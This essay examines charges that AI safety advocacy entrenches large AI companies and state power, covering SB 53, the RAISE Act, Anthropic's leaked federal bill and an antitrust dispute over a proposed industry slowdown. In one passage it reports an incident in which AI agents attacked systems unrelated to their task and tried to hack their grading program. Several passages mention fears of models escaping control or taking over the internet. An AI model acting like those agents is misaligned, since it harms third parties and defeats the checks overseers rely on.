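# Does AI safety advocacy serve state surveillance and corporate interests? The charges and the record of military and intelligence AI contracts

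## The accusation and the claims inside it

AI safety advocacy is public and political work for rules, testing or limits meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. In its best-known text, a one-sentence statement from 2023, more than 350 executives, engineers and researchers said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Since then advocates have asked governments to test the most capable systems, license the companies that build them, track the chips that run them and, in some cases, halt development by treaty.

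Critics on the left, on the libertarian right and within the safety movement object that such requests give power to security agencies and a few large AI companies. They argue that alarm about AI persuades the public to accept new state powers of surveillance and prohibition, and that the companies that raised the alarm then become approved suppliers, with fewer rivals and a government customer.

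Both sides can cite company conduct as evidence. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies that warn most about their own technology. In March 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Neither example shows whether a testing law would shut out small developers, or whether the academics who signed the 2023 sentence wanted anything of the kind.

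### The vocabulary of the dispute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The CDAO described frontier AI companies as firms that lead the development of such models and "pioneer efforts to address both the potential benefits and risks" of the technology. The Pentagon included work on risk in its description of the suppliers it had chosen, which is weak evidence that a reputation for safety can help a company sell to the military.

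Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training a frontier model takes so many chips that few companies can afford it, and since chips are physical objects from a small number of factories, officials can in principle count them. Much safety policy is therefore based on compute. *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department, recommended that Congress outlaw training above a certain amount of compute, a limit known as a compute threshold. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of AI marketing, singled out this proposal for attack. Supporters defend compute thresholds because they bind the richest developers first. Critics reply that the richest developers can also best afford the paperwork, and that enforcing a threshold requires somebody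 to check who is running what on which chips.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry shapes the rules or the regulator to its own advantage. U.S. airlines backed a 1938 law that put their routes and fares under federal control. For the next forty years, federal regulators admitted no new airline to the group that flew the main long-distance routes. Passengers often paid much less on flights within California or Texas, which those regulators did not control.

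Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional state powers seem justified. Six weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave investigators wider access to phone, internet and bank records, and many of those powers lasted beyond the emergency. The term can also apply to real threats. In *Locked Down*, an essay on AI policy, Leicht insists that securitisation is "not just a pejorative" when a technology carries real national security risks, and calls for dividing the resulting power among intelligence agencies, civilian agencies, the legislature and outside bodies.

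The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* explains that "safety" covers harm in general, including harm from a faulty machine, while "security" usually implies an enemy. The British government signaled a shift from safety to security in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### The critics

On the left, the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, holds that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, who left OpenAI in 2021, says in the institute's *Big Tech enters the war business* that the companies' talk of a struggle for civilisation is "simply a cover" for gathering more power and money. Chen (2023), policy director of Data & Society, another research group, warned in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that the safety label would turn political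 questions about data and labour into routine audits. The bluntest version appeared in The Nation in 2023, which argued that extinction warnings are marketing and protect the firms already in the market.

Peter Thiel, who co-founded the surveillance company Palantir, criticizes AI safety advocacy from the libertarian right. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes lectures in which he predicted that a tyrant would rise by promising "peace and safety", and counted the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the tyrant's foot soldiers. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*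 (2025). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Some safety advocates accuse the companies too. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, by a self-described member of the safety community, accused OpenAI of publicly asking for regulation while lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying the company was "gambling with our lives".

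These critics disagree about the effect of grand talk about AI. Khlaaf thinks it protects companies from regulation, while Sacks thinks it produces regulation, and blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Both could be right about different laws or companies, but a document that supports one view will often count against the other. They also want opposing remedies, since AI Now wants to hold large technology companies to account and Sacks wants fewer state rules.

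### Motive

The motive claim is that advocates issue warnings to gain control or profit. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three forms of it. The first is hype, in which saying a product could kill everyone implies that it must be good enough for office work. The second is distraction, in which coverage of extinction takes newspaper space away from plagiarism or water use. The third and most popular is capture, in which warnings promote the idea that a dangerous technology belongs with a few well-connected companies.

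The strongest evidence for any of these claims would be an internal message in which executives plan their warnings as sales or lobbying. A consistent pattern of asking for rules in public and fighting them in private would be weaker evidence. Warnings from people with nothing to sell, warnings that predate the business interest, and warnings that cost the speaker money would be evidence against the claims.

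Alexander presents much of this contrary evidence. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though he risked losing about $2 million in shares.

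That nearly rules out the idea that companies invented the fear. It does less to clear them of exploiting it, since people can believe something for a decade and still use it when it benefits them. *The Nation* noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, threatened to pull the company out of the European Union over proposed regulation, while suggesting that only firms able to invest in safety should develop AI. Together with the lobbying that Transformer described, this shows a gap between what OpenAI says and what it does, though it is much weaker evidence than an incriminating memo would be. Anthropic has drawn a milder complaint. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) found "no substantive indication" that the company was slowing its own model development after Amodei called on the industry to do so.

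A company may not have a single motive. In 2017 Page Hedley, then OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Alexander quotes Hedley's recollection, from *The New Yorker*, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept coming back to how to raise money and win. Amodei, who had hired Hedley, left OpenAI and founded a competitor.

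### Effect

The effect claim is that safety advocates' proposals would strengthen states or large companies even if every advocate is sincere. Thiel's argument now takes this form. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, recounts an essay Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe in 2026, which treats safety researchers as naive people unwittingly building the treaties and agencies that a future ruler would need.

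Chen takes a historical case from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration spoke of a "right to safety" to protect Black Americans from white mobs. Because it defined the evil as *lawless* violence, reformers tried to modernize police forces and make them follow proper procedure. According to Murakawa, this helped fill American prisons and prepared the way for police surveillance, even though the reformers had wanted racial equality.

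To test a claim about effects, one reads the rule and then watches what happens. The relevant details are who has to comply, what compliance costs a firm with twenty employees, and what officials may inspect and keep. A licence fee that startups and large companies both have to pay would support the critics, as would a power to search private computers without a warrant. An exemption for small developers would count against the critics, as would limiting inspections to a few very large data centres.

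Critics often leave out a comparison that is just as important, which is with what would have happened anyway. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes US controls on chip exports as mostly about competition with China, but says they have also become a safety measure because they limit who can build frontier systems. Anyone who blames safety advocates for those controls has to argue that Washington would have acted differently without them. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations replaced established safety engineering with vaguer methods, and that this lowered the standard AI must meet for military use. They likewise have to argue that the standard would have been higher without those companies and organisations.

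Alexander calls the stories about corporate plots "clearly false". His answer is largely persuasive about motive, but it doesn't refute the claim about effects, because a sincere person can still draft a rule that keeps competitors out of a market.

### Association

The association claim is that safety groups share money, staff or contracts with companies or security agencies. It is the easiest claim to prove, using grant records, employment histories and contracts, but on its own it gives the least support to the accusation.

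*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, gives a well-documented instance. In 2022, a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Müller and Spielkamp take this to demonstrate direct influence. The placement establishes a channel, but to establish influence they would need evidence of something that passed through it, such as a clause in a bill that began as a funder's draft.

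Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) relies on longer chains of association. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collaborates with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the US government, and METR's chief executive has argued for open borders. An adviser to an OpenAI grant programme proposed restrictions on Donald Trump's Facebook account in 2021. The foundation infers from links like these that a partisan class is taking charge of AI. Each link may be accurate, but the links don't show that METR or anyone else made a decision differently because of them. Evidence that an evaluator had softened a report to please a funder would be far stronger. When a group acts against those it depends on, that is evidence against such influence.

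The accusers have ties of their own. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) points to Sacks's extensive AI investments, and Palantir sells data analysis to governments. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts attacking safety advocates and traced much of the activity to accounts with links to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. Johnston concedes that the safety side is well funded too. Keyword searches of this kind find the most vocal accounts, so they are poor evidence that anyone directed the posts. Sacks's investments and Open Philanthropy's grants are reasons to check the capture charge and the safety warnings, but they don't make either false.

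Anthropic's case shows why each claim has to be judged separately. The company had a Pentagon contract, so its association with the military is on record. It then defied the Pentagon, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it only wanted military money. The government threw it out, which would be unlikely if the company had captured its regulator. But Sacks's complaint was about state laws, and whether Anthropic shaped those to suit itself can be judged only from the laws, not from its quarrel with the Pentagon.

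### Whom the charge could fit

"AI safety" covers at least four kinds of actor, and critics often convict one on evidence about another.

Safety companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, sell AI and warn about it. All three claims can apply to them, because they have a profit motive, propose rules for their own market and sign government contracts. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied companies' safety documents and concluded that the way these firms write about safety strengthens their legitimacy.

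Nonprofit AI safety campaigners and evaluators, and the foundations that fund them, have no model to sell, so a charge of profit-seeking fits them badly. They may still want influence, and it is fair to question their association with the companies they judge when those companies supply their money or staff.

For government bodies, the issue is what powers they hold and whom they serve. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, was formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Since the renaming, it has put more weight on national security and American competitiveness, according to Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*, and acts as "industry's primary point of contact" with the government. A critic could cite that description as evidence of both securitisation and capture, but it doesn't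 show that any charity or scientist asked for either.

Independent researchers are the hardest to accuse of wanting profit or control. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award, both began warning the public about AI in 2023, and Hinton left his job at Google to do so. Their reputations can still help pass a law that has effects they don't intend or control.

People also move between these groups. Paul Christiano worked on safety at OpenAI, then left in 2021 to found a nonprofit, so a charge against him has to specify the year.

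## Do safety rules protect the largest AI companies?

The charge against AI companies takes three forms, which are hype, distraction and capture. Capture, in which warnings lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, is the most serious. It is also the easiest to test, because laws are public and we can work out who has to pay to comply with them.

### Warnings as advertising and as distraction

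On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down. Three days later, Trent (2026) replied in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that talk of "existential risk" already served as Anthropic's marketing. Quartz had made a milder complaint about Amodei's January essay, calling it "a positioning statement" as well as a threat assessment.

This charge needs evidence that customers or investors responded to the warnings. The closest thing to it is an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Its reporter wrote that the companies saw Jacob Coxon's resignation as a chance to highlight their own safety work and pose as cautious market leaders, just when they needed fresh capital. Anthropic then raised about $81 billion in November, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic pulled off the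 biggest IPO ever* (2026). So the warnings didn't scare investors away, but the share sale doesn't show that they attracted any. Anthropic had also just reported two profitable quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI commercially, which are more ordinary reasons to buy shares.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes the distraction charge in the same story. She argues that talk of unproven threats suits Silicon Valley better than talk of hacking incidents, mass surveillance, war or the environmental impact of data centres. She said AI systems in military technology "are already used to kill people."

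Amodei's essay gives Shoker some support. The risks he lists near the start are loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption, but not war. However, one of his two main reasons for slowing down was a hacking incident that had already happened, and Anthropic had spent much of the year in a public quarrel with the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons, which would tend to keep those subjects in the news. Shoker's claim is about what newspapers and legislators would have focused on without the warnings. Anecdotes from either side can't settle that, but someone could test it by counting articles or bills before and after a wave of warnings.

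### From warning to barrier

Safety rules protect large companies only if several things happen in order. Warnings about AI have to persuade legislators to pass a law that requires work, such as tests, written reports, outside audits and lawyers to check all of it. Much of that work has to be a fixed cost, meaning it costs about the same whatever the size of the firm. Small firms have to pay it too, and it has to be high enough that some of them close, sell themselves to a bigger company or never start.

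Suppose that complying with a safety law costs $5 million a year. The figures in this table are invented.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Share of revenue if everyone complies | Share if firms under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| Mid-sized firm | $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Startup | $20 million | 25% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the startup pays a share of its revenue a thousand times as large as the giant's, and few investors would fund it. If it is exempt, it pays nothing, and the law slightly favours it over the giant.

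The exemption doesn't help the mid-sized firm, which still pays 33 times the giant's share. It also makes growing past the threshold less profitable, since a company with revenue of $495 million that expected to earn another $10 million would lose half the increase to compliance. A threshold can therefore protect startups and still leave the largest companies with an advantage over their closest competitors.

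Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, raises a further point in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Audits are fixed costs, whereas legal liability grows with what a product does and how many people use it. He thinks it telling that Amodei's essay asked for audits and left out liability. It is a good argument about which kinds of rule favour size, whatever one thinks of Amodei. (Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column at Erickson's request and concluded that the company was running a capture campaign. That makes a good joke, but a model has no special knowledge of its maker's motives.)

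The cost of real safety rules is uncertain. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* attributes to Scott Alexander an estimate of at most 1–2% of training costs. For a $100 million training run, that would be $1 million to $2 million, which is less than the invented figure above. A company that can pay for such a run is unlikely to fail because of the paperwork, though a firm with ten employees might if the law covered it. Longterm Wiki summarises a 2025 article in the journal *AI & Society* which argues that safety rules are especially easy for powerful companies to exploit. Even if that is generally right, the outcome depends on which companies legislators decide to cover.

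### The lines California and New York drew

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first US law written for frontier models. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
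|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier training | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
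| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

Few firms can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, so the run would take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. Newer chips lower the price, but it is still far more than a firm with $20 million in revenue and no rich backers could afford.

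California's law puts lighter duties on developers that cross the compute threshold but earn less than $500 million. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. Only larger developers must also write, publish and follow a full plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who can't afford their own. A company trying to keep rivals out would have little reason to ask for a public cluster.

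New York's change of threshold favoured new entrants. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If it spent $100 million on training a frontier model, the version that legislators passed would have covered it in full. Under the amended version, it would be exempt from the full duties until it had revenue. This may be a poor way to prevent catastrophes, since a lack of revenue doesn't make a model safer.

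These details weaken David Sacks's complaint about state laws, which he made two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Although Anthropic had endorsed the law, it requires little or nothing of the startups that Sacks said he was defending. His case would be stronger if it were about the combined burden of many state laws, because a small firm may need a lawyer just to confirm that it is exempt in all fifty states.

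If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $140 million now will cost $35 million in four years, and a fixed compute threshold will then cover much smaller firms. California's legislators anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year. In the meantime, the revenue threshold also protects small firms.

### Slowing down together

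In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for more than these state laws contain, for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

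He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He probably meant this to be reassuring, but critics can use the phrase against him.

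Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic. The company already does the kinds of testing and auditing it wants the government to require of everyone, so Anthropic would pay little extra under such rules while its competitors would have to catch up. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic could stay independent of it, and points out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

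Part of this objection would apply to any responsible company, because a firm that adopts a good practice early will spend less than others to comply when the practice becomes law. The important questions are whether the practice reduces the danger and whether a smaller firm could meet the requirement more cheaply.

The proposal became much more controversial because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to hold back a product. Amodei wrote that the government need not join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman answered that OpenAI welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements" but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law. OpenAI also told reporters that the laboratories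 needed independent auditors if the government wouldn't regulate them.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies' calls for antitrust exemptions. He said companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel".

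Ferguson worries about both a barrier to entry, which keeps new firms out, and a cartel, which stops existing firms from competing with each other. Incumbents that got both would face little competition.

The danger of an antitrust waiver depends on how broad it is. Consumers would lose nothing if it let Anthropic warn Google about a new way that models escape their controls, but letting the two companies agree on release dates would remove one of the main ways they compete. Amodei's public request was for a narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies privately approaching Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. If that account is right, the companies sought more in private than Amodei did in public. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether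 existing antitrust law allows competitors to cooperate on safety or whether the agencies need to give clearer guidance. If existing law does allow it, companies could share the warning about escaping models without a waiver.

On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies had already illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of the subscriptions. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other chief executives' approving replies as acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the law was a problem.

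Public approval of an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal. The plaintiffs have stronger evidence from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That establishes contact, but a court would still want to know what they agreed. The plaintiffs' argument is about effects, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, so Amodei's sincerity would not rebut it. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. That is prudent, because American courts generally protect firms that lobby together, even for laws that would hurt competition.

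But a slowdown wouldn't necessarily favour the leaders. A cap on how capable any model could be in a given year would give companies behind the frontier time to catch up, which would hurt Anthropic because it was ahead. A cap on how fast each company could improve would instead keep the companies in the same order, which would benefit Anthropic. Amodei's phrase about limiting the rate of progress fits either design, so judging whether his proposal serves Anthropic's commercial interests requires knowing which he would accept in law.

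Sacks wrote that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory ...". This test treats a company's request for a rule as proof of that motive, whatever the rule contains. A better test is to read the rules that the company drafts.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company confirmed that the draft was real. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out its main terms:

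- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
- The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the laboratories and their models. The laboratories could pay them, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.
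- An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it to the department.
- Federal law would override some state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported the same thresholds for deaths and damage.

The angriest response came from safety advocates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quotes the phrase "viscerally angry" from them. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, noted that it was unusual for the laboratory best known for promoting safety to be on the defensive. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He wrote that the draft would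 arguably make it even harder to stop a dangerous model, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation later.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, answered the critics publicly. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of human extinction seriously, criticized the answer point by point from the safety side in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

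Cimino said that Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. The draft let states keep their laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and their courts could still award damages. Cimino promised to clarify the states' remaining role, for example in setting standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not a very strong standard, so by Anthropic's own principle it should not override any state safety laws.

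Cimino explained that to block a model, the Commerce Department would go to a federal court with an independent evaluator's assessment. Anthropic wanted courts to act fast in an emergency and guard against abuse of the power, as they do with workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz thought the comparison was wrong because a factory accident does limited harm, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He wrote that officials had already done this with Anthropic's model Fable 5, but without a proper procedure. He also noted that the evaluator, chosen by the laboratory, would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it. He concluded that Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first.

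Cimino said the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion came directly from California law, and conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. Mowshowitz agreed that the threshold had always been a compromise, and thought the Hugging Face incident had strengthened the case for lowering it.

Anthropic has a fair argument for wanting a judge between itself and an official who can halt its product, since the Pentagon had blacklisted the company in March 2026 for refusing its terms. But a court hearing would add delay, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had been complaining that government was too slow. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

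The draft is the best evidence of capture from that autumn, because Anthropic wrote it and meant it to stay confidential. But it fits Sacks's version of the charge poorly. Its critics in the safety movement said that it asked too little of Anthropic and protected the company from both the states and the Commerce Department, not that it would crush startups. Regulated companies often want rules that are national, predictable and mild, and Anthropic seems to have wanted the same.

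Anthropic said it would revise the text. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation on five principles, which included embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to stop AI from completely taking over its own development. These proposals go well beyond the leaked draft. But they are an outline in an essay, whereas congressional staff had the draft as legislative text, so the draft remains the better guide to what the company would have settled for.

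### What the companies paid for

The lobbying record before 2026 is also some evidence against the idea that AI companies want heavy regulation to keep competitors out. The closest thing to such regulation was SB 1047, a California bill from 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked legislators to drop two parts of the bill: a new state agency and the power to penalise companies before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it.

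In 2025 the argument moved to preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. In March OpenAI asked the White House for a federal framework that would protect AI companies from state laws. Congress then considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, which Amodei opposed in *The New York Times*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That summer Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed federal or European ones. Anthropic's position on preemption in the leaked draft was closer to OpenAI's than its earlier stand suggested it would be.

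Both companies disclosed about $3 million each in federal lobbying for 2025, compared with about $26 million for Meta. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts), raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules over state laws. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave in his own name. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political groups to work on state elections, and they had about $65 million by early 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

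These are early figures for a campaign that ran until November, but they show where most of the industry's money was. If Meta and Brockman had thought that safety laws would give the largest companies control of the market, they would have had good reason to fund support for such laws. Instead, they spent money to stop them. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so it could sincerely have feared the cost of such laws to them. Anthropic is the exception among the large developers, and its $20 million is consistent both with a belief in safeguards and with a wish to have allies write them.

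### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Alexander tried to dispose of the whole family of corporate stories. He gave three arguments.

Alexander begins with people who have nothing to sell. In the 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, fear of extinction was widespread, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton, after leaving Google, put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Paul Christiano, after leaving OpenAI, gave even odds of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the chance is about 80%. Alexander concludes that people inside AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who left them or were never there. He also mentions the opposite case of Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and says he isn't worried.

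Besides the 2013 debate, Alexander cites a July 2017 podcast on which Amodei, then an ordinary OpenAI employee, said he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they would cooperate. Amodei therefore had the idea for the cooperation he proposed in September 2026 at least nine years earlier, when he had no company of his own to protect. Alexander adds that Amodei's caution repeatedly brought him into conflict with Brockman, whose commercial faction at OpenAI usually won.

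Finally, Alexander argues that if these plots were real "they would be incredibly dumb". Frightening the public about one's own product has obvious drawbacks as a way to make money, and several appeared in the autumn of 2026. President Trump called the danger a "HOAX", the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was suspicious, subscribers sued, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet department to police AI. Trump also asked why industry leaders would want regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A company that only wanted profit could have spent money to keep the rules light, as the backers of Leading the Future did.

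The survey and the dates rebut the claim about motive but not the claim about effect, because the concern of a thousand academics doesn't reduce what a small firm pays for an audit.

The argument that safety rules can't benefit the largest companies because they would hurt them holds only for some rules. A ban on building more capable models would be ruinous for Anthropic, so it would be foolish for the company to plot for one. But a national standard with a high bar for blocking models, evaluators paid by the company and fewer state laws would suit it quite well. Executives also make bad bets, so a campaign's failure is weak evidence that nobody planned it.

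### The MisAnthropic Statement

In November 2026 the accusation of self-interest came from within the safety movement. Alexander's evidence about independent researchers can't rebut this version, because independent researchers made it. On November 18, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape control. The signatories write that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and that it has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". They call on readers to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

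One of the organisations behind it was the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, which Amodei signed. The nonprofit's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) described the company as trying to "consolidate power".

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, pointed to the strange mixture of signatories. They include Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a safety campaign group, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for longer than almost anyone. They also include Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leader of a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, also signed.

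Some of the signatories have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes the open models that strict rules might limit. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Their interests are a reason to check the statement, if Anthropic's are a reason to check its warnings. But most of the signatories named first are academics or campaigners with no product in the market.

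The leaked bill gives the statement's complaint about self-serving regulation a solid basis. The statement also complains of weakened pledges, and in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy and dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safeguards were adequate. The company argued that stopping alone while others continued would not make the world safer. That may be true, but the promise had been worth something because it was hard to keep. The charge that Anthropic is trying to amass power is harder to assess, since any company that grows quickly in an important industry will gain power whether or not it wants it for its own sake.

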